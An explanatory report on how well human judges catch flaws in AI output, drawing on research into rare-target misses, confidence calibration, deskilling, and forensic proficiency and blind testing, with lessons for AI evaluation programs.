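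Even experts miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine breast screening, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed almost as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine screening and 12% in the later session.

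One explanation is that people stop looking too soon. In some visual searches, they catch their own mistakes if they get a chance to reconsider. Another explanation is that they demand stronger evidence before they report something rare. Research on matching faces to ID cards mostly supports the second explanation.

Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, tested 54 untrained people and 24 professionals who had checked IDs for at least a year. Each person compared 100 pairs of photographs, of which 10%, 50% or 90% showed two different people. Both groups accepted more fake IDs when fakes were rare, and rejected more genuine IDs when genuine ones were rare. A shift in threshold explains this better than carelessness does, because people lean towards the answer that has usually been right. Carelessness alone would give little reason for the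 errors to reverse.

Few professionals took part, but Weatherford and colleagues found the same pattern in two further experiments with videos and passports. They also describe earlier attempts to correct the shift in face matching, in which extra time, warnings about errors and bursts of frequent fakes all failed to remove it. In one experiment, feedback made it worse, perhaps because people who get feedback on a run of genuine IDs mostly learn that they were right to accept them.

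A judge who wants to be right as often as possible should raise the threshold for flagging an output when flaws are rare. Under the signal detection model, if 3% of outputs are flawed and d′ is 1.4, the judge would maximize accuracy by catching only about 3% of the flaws. An evaluation program that rewards judges for accuracy therefore encourages them to miss rare flaws. This high threshold is wrong only because missing a dangerous answer usually does more harm than checking a sound one twice.

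Adding more judges may not help either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students were told what share of the cells was cancerous. When it was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more. Majority voting amplifies whatever most judges already do. If three independent judges each have a 30% chance of catching a flaw, as in the example above, at least two of them will catch it only about 22% of the time.

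The effect doesn't appear in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. More importantly, none of these experiments asked people to look for mistakes in an AI system's answers. It would be surprising if judges of AI output didn't show the effect, but its size in their work is unknown.

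A recent study of programmers offers a hint. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six small programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two others it had an obvious defect that made an automatic check fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that the check did not detect. For example, the code in a billing task ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

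The participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They fixed 12 of 24 when the silent defect came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A single correct task could be enough to make people relax, although only six people were in the group that had one in between. Rarity can't explain the misses overall, since four of the six tasks contained a defect.

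### When experience teaches

Years of experience don't guarantee that judges know when to trust themselves. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of experts such as firefighters, agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must offer regular cues to what is going on or what will happen next, and people must have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighting has fairly regular cues, while long-term political forecasting has almost none. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor sign that either condition holds, because people feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is bad.

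The cues people use to judge AI output are often reliable only for a while. In Russell and colleagues' study, Expert 3's rule for spotting AI articles worked until a new model arrived. The cues firefighters learn last longer because fire behaves much the same from year to year.

Some cues should last longer. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, studied how programmers check assertions, which are lines of code stating a condition that a program's result must meet. They asked ten programmers to think aloud while checking five assertions each. Assertions were easier to judge when the programmers could compare them part by part with the description of what the program should do. That method doesn't depend on which AI system wrote the assertion. Intuition served the programmers less well. They used it in 12 of the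 50 verdicts and got 7 of those wrong, out of only 11 wrong verdicts in all. (They may have turned to intuition because those assertions were harder.)

A bigger problem is that judges of AI output often never learn whether their verdicts were right. Partial feedback can even be harmful. Suppose a program rechecks only the outputs that a judge flags. With the newer system in the opening example, the judge would learn about 29 needless flags but none of the 21 missed flaws, and might reasonably conclude that they should flag less.

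A study of passport officers shows how little experience alone can teach. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked officers to compare photographs with the people in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. In a second test they did no better than students, and in a third no better than the general population. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to how long they had served or how much training they had received.

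This fits Kahneman and Klein's account, since an officer who accepts an impostor will rarely find out. But White and colleagues' result is about accuracy. Explaining overconfidence would also require evidence that officers grow more confident over the years, which is plausible but a separate claim.

Forensic examiners have a similar problem with feedback, and many don't know how often their field gets things wrong. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* (Scurich, Garrett and Thompson, 2022) summarizes a survey of 183 examiners by Murrie, Gardner and colleagues, *Perceptions and estimates of error rates in forensic science* (2019). Some examiners thought a false positive, which usually means declaring a match that isn't there, was impossible, while others put the rate as high as 50%. When asked for the source of their estimate, 79% could not give one, and only 12 people could name a specific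 study.

Scurich and colleagues then surveyed 79 firearms examiners. About a third gave no estimate of the false positive rate in their field. The rest gave figures from 0.01% to 10%, with a median of 1%. The median is close to the rate of 1 in 66, or about 1.5%, estimated in a study that presidential science advisers cited in 2016. But the examiners' estimates varied a thousandfold, which suggests that many were guessing.

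The questions in these surveys were about whole fields, so the answers don't show that examiners overrate their own work. Examiners might still do so, partly because their colleagues' agreement reassures them. Nearly 95% of the firearms examiners who answered said that the colleague who checks their conclusions rarely or never disagrees, but such agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

Clear feedback can help judges fix more defects. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did six tasks in two rounds of three, and saw how their first three solutions had performed before starting the second round. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may account for some of the gain. But their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 out of 5 to 4.09.

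### Does confidence follow accuracy?

Three studies from 2026 suggest that judges' confidence barely follows their accuracy, since they feel at most slightly surer of their right verdicts than of their wrong ones. The table gives average confidence in two of the studies, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Judgment | When right | When wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is this face AI-generated? (Ivory and colleagues) | 3.83 | 3.51 |
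| Is this voice AI-generated? (Ivory and colleagues) | 3.83 | 3.74 |
| Code with a silent defect, first round (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Code with a silent defect, second round (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 4.22 | 3.94 |

The first two rows come from *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 172 young adults on 40 faces and 40 voices, half of them AI-generated. Participants judged 65.5% of the faces correctly (d′ 0.85) but only 54.0% of the voices (d′ 0.20). Yet they were as confident about voices as about faces (averages of 3.79 and 3.74).

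Confidence seems to have been partly a personal habit. People's average confidence about faces explained 66% of the variation in their confidence about voices, while their skill with faces explained only 2% of the variation in their skill with voices.

Ivory and colleagues also used a measure called the AUROC to calculate how well confidence separated each person's right verdicts from their wrong ones. It is roughly the chance that a person was more confident in a right verdict than in a wrong one. A score of 1 means confidence separates them perfectly, and 0.5 means it doesn't help. The average was 0.59 for faces and 0.48 for voices, so choosing only the least confident verdicts to recheck would have helped a little with faces and not at all with voices.

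This comparison is useful for evaluation programs because the same people were much less accurate on one task than on the other, and their confidence didn't reflect the difference. Still, recognizing faces and voices are different skills. A judge who moves from evaluating one language model to evaluating its successor is doing the same job on harder material, and might notice the difficulty more easily.

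Judging correctness produces similar results. In their main experiment, Kaufman and colleagues asked 86 programmers to judge AI-written assertions, half of which were correct. The programmers caught 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly flagged 26% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether their verdict was right or wrong. Neither Python experience nor AI experience predicted accuracy. In one case, 92% of the programmers approved a correct assertion, but only 10% noticed the flaw in an incorrect assertion about the same program.

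Some of the assertions came with an AI-written comment. Programmers who saw a comment that left out part of what the assertion checked were more confident than those who saw no comment (4.25 against 3.99). They were also right less often (54% of the time against 63%), but this difference was not statistically significant, while the drop relative to complete comments was. An incomplete explanation can therefore raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy.

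Dissanayake and colleagues' participants seem to have been confident partly because they had checked the output. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix. In 65 of the 71 cases, they had done more than run the automatic check. But in 23 cases their checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work, and were unlikely to expose the defect. In five others, they produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

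A different question worked better. When participants rated how thoroughly they had checked the code, the average was 4.14 for the silent defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. Evaluation programs might learn more by asking judges what they checked than by asking how sure they are. (Some of that difference could arise because people who find a defect naturally feel that they were thorough.)

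There is some encouraging evidence that more confident judges are more accurate. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) had 1,664 adults judge 20 portraits each, half of them real photographs and half generated by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Participants were right 85.2% of the time. After the last portrait, but before seeing their score, they rated their ability to detect AI images. Those who rated themselves higher tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 among phone users and 0.27 among computer users (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

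Older participants were both less accurate and less confident. That counts against any simple claim that people who lack a skill don't know it.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, report a correlation of 0.38, but they reused the same human data, so this is not independent support. They also conclude that AI models haven't matched people's "calibration", by which they mainly mean that people's threshold was close to neutral at every age, whereas many models leaned heavily towards "real" or "AI". This is a finding about bias, and because participants rated their confidence only once, the data can't show whether they were surer of their right verdicts than of their wrong ones.

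A correlation like Kim and Kim's suggests that confident people are somewhat better judges on average, so a program could use it to help choose judges, but not to decide which of a judge's verdicts to trust.

Researchers sometimes claim overconfidence without measuring it. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) found that 165 people were right only 54% of the time on a deliberately difficult set of pictures. He hypothesized that most people overestimate their ability to spot AI images, but he didn't ask the participants how confident they were, so they may have known they were guessing.

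### Losing skill by relying on AI

Judges could also lose skill by letting AI tools do part of the checking. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compared colonoscopies performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it.

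Critics offered other explanations. The study was observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Doctors were also busier in the later period, when the centers performed 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with AI, and tired doctors may find less. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill.

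The last objection is weaker than it looks, because the doctors might have kept their skill but become less attentive after getting used to the AI's prompts. The result for patients would be much the same. But the study can't show whether the cause was a loss of skill, a change of habit, or a change in patients or workload. It also measured how often doctors found an adenoma, not the share of adenomas they found, since nobody knows how many there were. The researchers used records of past examinations, so they couldn't tell whether the doctors had noticed a change in themselves.

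Evidence about people who work with AI-written code and text is mixed. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues had noticed a decline, saying "my coding skills are getting rusty" from relying on AI. In their experiment, participants with more experience of AI agents caught about as many silent defects as those with less. Russell and colleagues found that frequent users of AI were far better than other people at recognizing AI-written articles. Using AI may teach people what its output looks like while giving them less practice at the work itself.

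### What is shown and what is inferred

These studies show that people can be confident and wrong about AI output, and that their confidence is often a poor guide to which verdicts are wrong. They measure the degree of overconfidence less precisely, because a rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a probability and can't be compared directly with the share of verdicts that were right. Still, that rating seems too high for programmers who caught only half the incorrect assertions.

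A stronger claim is that judges who were once accurate stay just as confident after AI systems improve and their accuracy falls. None of these studies followed anyone's confidence through such a decline. Russell and colleagues came close, since their experts rated their confidence in every verdict, but only Expert 3's accuracy collapsed.

It is still reasonable to infer that judges can stay confident as their accuracy falls. Ivory and colleagues' participants were no less confident on the task they did worse at, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were no more confident after they had improved. If confidence doesn't change with differences that large within a single session, it probably won't fall during a slow decline in accuracy over several months, especially when flaws are rare and most verdicts are still right. The main reason for doubt is the portrait study, where the less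 accurate participants tended to know they were less accurate.

An evaluation program therefore can't rely on its judges to report that their accuracy has fallen. To find out whether a drop in their confidence signals a drop in accuracy, the program would have to record their confidence on items with known answers before and after each change to the AI system.

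## What do announced tests of forensic experts show, and what do they hide?

Forensic examiners rarely learn whether their conclusions were right, so their field long relied on its own assurances of accuracy. Scurich and Albright explain that American courts took training and years of practice as signs that an examiner's opinions were accurate.

*Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* describes extravagant past claims that fingerprint identification had a "zero error rate" when done by experienced examiners. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the error rate was one in 11 million cases, on the basis that the FBI knew of only one mistake.

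Two reports changed what courts and laboratories expected. In 2009 the National Research Council, in a study requested by Congress, sharply criticized the scientific basis of many forensic methods and called for research on their accuracy. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), went further and argued that neither experience nor agreement among practitioners could replace measured error rates. It contrasted the claim of one error in 11 million with the FBI Laboratory's own later studies, which pointed to roughly one in several hundred.

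PCAST also criticized firearms examiners' definition of a match as circular. The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE) allows an examiner to declare a match when two sets of marks are in "sufficient agreement". Agreement is sufficient when the examiner considers it practically impossible that another tool made the marks. This definition doesn't show how often examiners are right, so researchers have to test them.

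### A black-box study, step by step

*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) describes a large black-box study in which the FBI Laboratory tested 173 qualified examiners from 41 states, none of them from the FBI.

The researchers first fired more than 28,000 rounds from pistols of three makes, using guns and ammunition chosen to make the test difficult. Most of the pistols had parts that the factory had made one after another, which tends to make their marks more alike, and the ammunition was steel, which takes marks less clearly than brass.

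They then assembled sets of one questioned bullet or cartridge case and two reference items from a single gun. Everything in a set came from the same make and model of gun, so examiners couldn't rule out a match on an obvious difference such as caliber. The questioned item truly matched in about a third of the sets, but the share varied from 20% to 46%, so an examiner couldn't deduce the remaining answers by counting the matches already found.

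Each mailed packet contained 15 sets of bullets and 15 sets of cartridge cases. Examiners compared the items in each set under a microscope, without their laboratories' usual checks, and judged the set a match, a non-match, inconclusive or unsuitable. They knew they were in a study, but the staff who corresponded with them knew nothing about individual items, so they couldn't give away an answer.

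Finally, the researchers compared the answers with their records. In the table, a false positive is a declared match between items from different guns, and a false negative is a declared non-match between items from the same gun. The table leaves out comparisons for which examiners judged the items unsuitable or gave no clear answer, which made up fewer than 2% of the 8,640 comparisons.

| | Bullets | Cartridge cases |
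|---|---|---|
| Sets from different guns | 2,842 | 2,835 |
| False positives | 20 (0.70%) | 26 (0.92%) |
| Sets from the same gun | 1,405 | 1,420 |
| False negatives | 41 (2.92%) | 25 (1.76%) |

These rates treat "inconclusive" as no error, although examiners gave that answer for 65% of the bullet sets from different guns.

The averages hide large differences between examiners. Thirteen of the 173 examiners made 54 of the 112 errors, and the worst six made 33. If the errors had been spread at random, the 13 examiners with the most would have made only about 32, a rough figure because some examiners did more comparisons than others. One examiner declared matches in 4 of 18 bullet sets from different guns, a false-positive rate of 22%. Neither years of experience nor type of training predicted who would make errors.

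An evaluation program that tracked only its judges' average error rate could easily overlook a judge like that. PCAST drew the same conclusion for forensic laboratories and recommended testing every examiner.

Black-box studies of prints have found a similar imbalance between the two kinds of error. Ulery and colleagues published the FBI Laboratory's first results on fingerprint examiners in 2011, and PCAST gave that study much of the credit for establishing that fingerprint comparison is valid. A later black-box study tested 226 examiners on palm prints and found a false-positive rate of 0.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.5%, according to the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019*. Examiners seem to set a high threshold for declaring a match, accepting more missed matches to avoid false ones.

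### Volunteers and missing answers

Black-box studies rely on volunteers, and PCAST raised the concern that better examiners may be more willing to join. Monson and colleagues replied that nobody has shown that volunteers are better than other examiners. They also compared 113 examiners who did more of the bullet comparisons with 59 who did fewer, and found no significant difference in their errors. This gives some reassurance about examiners who dropped out partway, but the comparison doesn't cover the 83 who expressed interest and never took part, or those who never came forward.

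Missing answers can also make examiners look too accurate, if they skip the items they find hardest. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2023) examined the data from the palm-print study. Of the examiners who had agreed to take part, 44% answered none of the items that count towards the false-positive rate, and the others left 37% of theirs unanswered.

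Khan and Carriquiry calculated that an error rate reported as 0.4% could be at least 8.4% after allowing for missing answers. The higher figure is a possibility, not an estimate, because researchers have released too little data to establish why answers are missing. AI evaluation programs could have the same problem if they let judges skip test items or quit halfway. They would at least need to record which items each judge skipped.

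### Bullet test 23-5262

Laboratories also need regular proficiency tests to keep their accreditation. Many buy them from Collaborative Testing Services (CTS), a company that mails out kits, scores the answers and publishes the results. Examiners' error rates on its firearms tests are generally 1% or less. CTS says its tests don't establish error rates for the profession, but lawyers and examiners often cite them in court as if they did.

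In October 2023, CTS released test 23-5262. Item 1 was three bullets that CTS had fired from one pistol, which the instructions described as the suspect's. Items 2 to 5 were single bullets, supposedly from a crime scene. Examiners had to decide whether the suspect's pistol had fired each one.

It had fired none of them. Items 2, 3 and 5 came from a second pistol with the same general rifling, the pattern of grooves that a barrel presses into a bullet. Item 4 came from a pistol with a different type of rifling, so it should have been easy to rule out. The table shows the 280 participants' answers (one gave none for item 4).

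| Did the suspect's pistol fire it? | Yes | No | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 2 | 57 (20.4%) | 88 (31.4%) | 135 (48.2%) |
| Item 3 | 51 (18.2%) | 92 (32.9%) | 137 (48.9%) |
| Item 4 | 1 (0.4%) | 275 (98.2%) | 3 (1.1%) |
| Item 5 | 53 (18.9%) | 92 (32.9%) | 135 (48.2%) |

Every "yes" was a false positive. Excluding item 4, which was easy, examiners gave 161 false positives in 840 comparisons (19.2%). Altogether, 61 examiners (22%) gave at least one. CTS accepted both "no" and "inconclusive" as correct for the three harder bullets, partly because "inconclusive" was the most common answer.

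### Were the examiners or the test at fault?

AFTE appointed a committee to investigate, which found no sign that CTS had mixed up the bullets (AFTE, 2024), so the errors seem to have been real. It concluded that some examiners had let considerations other than the marks influence them, some had misunderstood their laboratories' rules about inconclusive answers, and some had treated a lack of disagreement between the bullets as agreement.

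Two of the examiners who spoke to the committee described how this happened. One had taken CTS tests since 1998 without ever giving a wrong or inconclusive answer. This examiner spent nearly ten hours on the test, much longer than usual, felt that a definite answer should be possible, and confidently matched item 5 to the suspect's pistol.

The other examiner had spent 32 hours on the bullets and planned to answer "inconclusive" for all three. Three days before the deadline, the laboratory changed its quality manual to require it to report inconclusive answers on proficiency tests to its accreditor. The examiner took this to mean that a definite answer was required and chose the nearest one, a match. The change affected the examiner's decision threshold without affecting what the examiner could see in the marks.

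AFTE's survey of participants suggests that these cases weren't unusual. Fifteen people reported 38 false matches among items 2, 3 and 5. They said they had seen enough agreement between the bullets for 18 of the matches and had used other reasoning for the other 20, most often assuming that the test must contain a match. On average they remembered being only "somewhat confident". But only about a quarter of the examiners who made false matches responded, and they did so after CTS had published the answers, which gave them reason to remember more doubt than they had felt.

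Scurich and Albright argue that AFTE focused too much on examiners' failings and overlooked weaknesses in the test and in the profession's working practices. This criticism is only partly fair, since AFTE also found that the kits varied and asked CTS to improve its quality control. The test's design also can't easily explain all the errors, because in nearly half of the reported false matches, the examiners believed that the marks themselves justified the answer. Scurich and Albright suggest that expecting a match may have made examiners see more agreement than there was, but the survey can't show whether this happened.

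The overall rate also combines groups with very different error rates. Among American participants, 9.2% made at least one false match, compared with 51.2% of those from other countries. AFTE therefore warns against using the result as an error rate for the whole profession, but it acknowledges that even the American figure is very different from the results of earlier tests.

### Five faults in test design

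Scurich and Albright's criticisms apply to many forensic tests besides this one, and each fault could also affect a test of AI judges. (They don't discuss AI, so the comparisons below are inferences.)

Item 4 did little to separate good examiners from poor ones, because 275 of 279 got it right. The one participant who answered "yes" probably did so by mistake, since they wrote elsewhere on the form that a second gun had fired the bullet. A test made up mostly of such easy items can identify people who lack basic competence, but it can't rank the rest.

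An AI evaluation program would have this problem if it planted only obvious errors. Suppose two judges each catch 95% of obvious errors, but one catches 60% of subtle errors and the other 30%. They would earn the same score on the program's test. The difference between them would matter most with a new generator that makes few obvious errors.

Laboratories pay for the tests that their own staff must pass, which puts pressure on test providers to make them easy. The president of CTS told a government commission's subcommittee in 2015, "Easy tests are favored by the community." PCAST recommended that a third party with nothing to gain from the results should oversee testing.

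But the same president also wrote, in Collaborative Testing Services' *AFTE PTRC Report Statement* (2024), that customers often complain that proficiency tests are too easy to judge ability. CTS designed test 23-5262 in response, and the test turned out harder than intended. Still, a company that supplies judges to AI developers would have an obvious interest in high scores if it also wrote the judges' tests. So would a research team that wanted to report that its judges were reliable.

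No two participants had quite the same test kit, because two bullets from the same gun can carry noticeably different marks. One member of AFTE's committee bought two kits and found that only one had enough detail for definite answers.

AFTE also scanned ten kits with an instrument that scores the similarity of two surfaces from 0 to 1. The three pairings of items 2, 3 and 5 scored from 0.49 to 0.62 in one kit but only from 0.28 to 0.31 in another, although the same gun had fired all these bullets. The suspect's bullets in the second kit were even less alike, scoring from 0.22 to 0.24 with one another, barely above the highest score for bullets from different guns, 0.21. A wrong answer might therefore be due to the kit as much as to the examiner.

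AI evaluators can avoid this more easily, because they can give every judge identical copies of a text. They would recreate the problem if they gave each judge a different random selection of outputs, or if they compared this year's scores with last year's on a different set of items. In the second case, harder items could make the judges seem to have got worse. Repeating some of last year's items would help show whether the judges or the items had changed, provided the judges didn't remember the repeated ones.

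Many test-takers assumed that at least one bullet had to match. Scurich and Albright describe an examiner with more than 30 years' experience who made the same assumption in an earlier firearms test that had many false positives. Casework can also encourage this assumption. Some forms that accompany evidence include the request "Please match these bullets to this gun". When a national database of ballistic images suggests a link between two crimes, its output includes a statement that an examiner must confirm the lead.

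A judge of AI output who knows that a test contains planted errors may similarly search until something looks wrong. That would raise both the catch rate and the false-flag rate. A program could reduce the effect by varying the share of flawed items, as Monson and colleagues varied the share of matches, and by telling judges that some batches may contain no flaws.

Test 23-5262 went to the opposite extreme and contained no true matches, so an examiner who answered "no" to everything without looking would have earned a perfect score. The test could measure false positives but not false negatives, so it couldn't measure how well examiners distinguish matches from non-matches. A test of human judges would have the same limitation if the AI answers in it were all sound or all flawed.

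Many laboratories have a second examiner verify each conclusion. In two cases, the verifier already knew the first examiner's answer, so the second opinion wasn't independent. The colleague who verified the veteran's wrong match on item 5 agreed without discussion. The verifier for the examiner who misread the quality manual was hesitant too, but had read the same manual and gave way for the same reason. AFTE recorded that neither verification was blind, but none of its recommendations deals with this.

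Scurich and Albright consider verification worse than useless when the second examiner knows the first one's conclusion, because it gives the impression that two people reached the same conclusion independently. They found only one study of the effect of that knowledge in firearms work, by Mattijssen and colleagues (2020). The odds that the second examiner would disagree were five times as high when that examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. The difference was larger when the first examiner had the higher professional status. The study shows that knowing a colleague's verdict produces more agreement, but it used real cases without known answers, so it can't show whether blind verification catches more errors.

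The counterpart in AI evaluation is a second judge who sees the first judge's score or comments before grading an answer. A judge who first sees an automated grader's verdict is in a similar position. The program could still use such reviews to discuss difficult cases, but it shouldn't count them as second opinions.

### Do test items resemble real work?

Examiners can fairly object that tests differ from casework, but a test could be either easier or harder than casework. CTS's usual tests may make examiners look more accurate than they are. Monson and colleagues chose guns and ammunition that were hard to work with, and suggest that the error rates they found may be an upper limit for casework. Test 23-5262 was also difficult. Three laboratories tried it before its release, and one called it the hardest proficiency test they had ever received, but also said it was more like casework than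 other tests.

Scurich and Albright point out that nobody has shown how the difficulty of CTS's items compares with the range of difficulty in real cases. Without that evidence, we can't use a test's error rate to estimate the risk of error in court. AI evaluators could do better by drawing test items from the same generator and kinds of request as the judges' ordinary work.

Tests can also take away things that help examiners in real cases. One examiner who made false matches on test 23-5262 said that in casework they would have fired more bullets from the suspect's pistol, because the samples were poor. Another worked in a laboratory that reviewed casework before reporting it but did not review proficiency tests. Similarly, a judge of AI output who can look things up in ordinary work may do worse on a test that forbids it.

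AFTE also argues against applying past error rates to current work because a laboratory that discovers an error investigates and corrects the cause, making the same error less likely. This is reasonable if the laboratory finds the true cause. It is less convincing for errors that come from an examiner's general way of judging marks, and it does not apply to errors that nobody discovers.

*Report of Findings RISCL*, a report on the Rhode Island state crime laboratory, also rejects profession-wide error rates because it attributes the errors in published studies to the individuals who made them. Monson and colleagues' study supports this premise, since its errors were concentrated among a few examiners. But anyone relying on a particular examiner still needs to know whether that examiner is one of the few who make many errors. The argument therefore supports testing each examiner, not disregarding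 test results.

Scurich and Albright compare proficiency testing to checking a measuring instrument's calibration. An instrument that passes may still give wrong readings in the field, but one that fails can't be trusted there. The comparison works less well when the test itself causes an examiner's failure. The examiner who misread the quality manual made three false matches on the test, but would apparently have answered "inconclusive" in casework.

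PCAST expects announced tests to overestimate accuracy, because people behave differently when they know someone is checking their work. That may be true of most examiners, but knowing it was a test made this one do worse. An announced test alone can't show how much this knowledge changes accuracy, or even whether it helps or hurts a particular examiner.

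## What changes when experts do not know they are being tested?

When people know they are being tested, they may take more time than usual, ask a colleague or look for a trick. Researchers call such changes in behavior under observation the Hawthorne effect, and a blind test shouldn't cause them.

Knowing about a test can change a judge's skill, their threshold for flagging an answer, or both, and the catch rate alone doesn't show which. Suppose a judge catches 80% of the flawed answers in an announced test but only 60% of those hidden in ordinary work. If the false-flag rate also drops, from 15% to 5%, d′ (a measure of how well the judge tells flawed answers from sound ones) is about 1.9 both times, so the announcement only made the judge more willing to flag answers. If the false-flag rate stays at 15%, d′ falls from 1.9 to 1.3, so the judge is less accurate in ordinary work, perhaps because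 they read less carefully.

Evidence from medical laboratories suggests that the difference can be large. In a comparison by the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, most laboratories had perfect scores on announced tests. The same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on samples that arrived as ordinary work with fake paperwork. They had treated the announced samples differently, for example by assigning their most experienced staff, repeating the analysis or sending the sample to another laboratory. *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* (Boone, Hansen and colleagues, 1982), a report on three years of CDC surveys, concluded that good results on mailed tests don't necessarily mean good results with patients' samples.

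These results are decades old and come from laboratory analysis, so the 27-point figure may not apply to people judging text. But a judge of AI output could give test items similar special treatment by rereading them, looking things up or asking someone else.

### How Houston hides its tests

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a local government corporation that works mainly for the city's police, has put blind tests into its ordinary casework since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how.

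Staff in the center's Quality Division, which is separate from the laboratory sections, first invent a case. They take a name and date of birth from a fake-name website and an address from an online map, and get a real case number from the police records system. They then prepare evidence with a known answer. For a drunk-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol concentration and remove the vendor's label. For a fingerprint case, colleagues leave prints on objects such as drink cans or tools. These colleagues' prints are in the local police database under false names.

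The evidence goes through the police property room, where it gets an ordinary barcode. The request for analysis is made in the name of a real police officer, with the officer's consent. The Quality Division then tells the officer about the test, so that the officer won't reveal it if an analyst calls with a question.

The laboratory's software can hide a test from everyone outside the Quality Division, but some managers have to know about the tests. Firearms managers produce the fired bullets used in the tests and review the results. Drug supervisors avoid giving similar tests to analysts who sit near each other. Fingerprint managers assign most of the comparison tests so that no examiner sees the same false name too often, but some tests go in without the managers' knowledge.

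Between September 2015 and December 2018, the center submitted 973 cases and completed 901. Analysts recognized 51 as tests. Of the 901, 40 were blind verifications, in which a second firearms examiner repeats a comparison without seeing the first examiner's conclusion. The table leaves these cases out because those examiners knew they were doing blind verifications.

| Section | Blind tests completed | Recognized as tests |
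|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 (3%) |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 (11%) |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 (1%) |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 (9%) |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| DNA, digital, audio and video | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 861 | 51 (6%) |

The true number may be higher, since analysts could have recognized a test without reporting it. The center encourages them to report tests by giving a Starbucks gift card for each one they correctly identify, and it charges $1 for a wrong guess. Analysts must also explain what made them suspicious, which helps the Quality Division make better tests. According to Hundl and colleagues, the reward had a drawback in that it made analysts hyperaware of the program.

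The center rated all 901 completed cases satisfactory, even though staff made mistakes in at least two. In one drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint processing, and went ahead with a drug analysis that made the processing impossible. In another case, an analyst captured only some of the text messages on a phone. The center changed its procedures after both. An announced test would probably not have exposed the first mistake, because announced tests don't usually go through a laboratory's ordinary intake.

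### Firearms and fingerprints

*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 570 determinations from 51 firearms cases completed between December 2015 and June 2021. Examiners never declared a match between items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun.

But the examiners often gave no definite answer. Neuman and colleagues put the share of inconclusive answers at 40.3%, after excluding 12 comparisons for which nobody could establish the truth. That calculation includes 29 items, mostly fragments, that examiners correctly called unusable. Among the remaining 529 comparisons, which did have a definite correct answer, the share was 42.5%.

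| Items compared | Comparisons | Correct definite answer | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, same gun | 192 | 83 (43%) | 109 (57%) |
| Bullets, different guns | 72 | 13 (18%) | 59 (82%) |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 194 | 184 (95%) | 10 (5%) |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 71 | 24 (34%) | 47 (66%) |

In all 13 cases where examiners correctly excluded a bullet, they relied on general features such as the pattern of rifling. They never excluded one because of the fine marks that distinguish two guns of the same type.

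The absence of errors therefore partly reflects caution. The center counts "inconclusive" as satisfactory if the evidence justifies it, and it chose difficult evidence, so that answer was often reasonable. But a judge of AI output who answered "cannot tell" whenever an item was difficult could also avoid errors and be of little use. Each conclusion was also the joint opinion of two examiners, and 51 cases are too few to rule out a low but important error rate.

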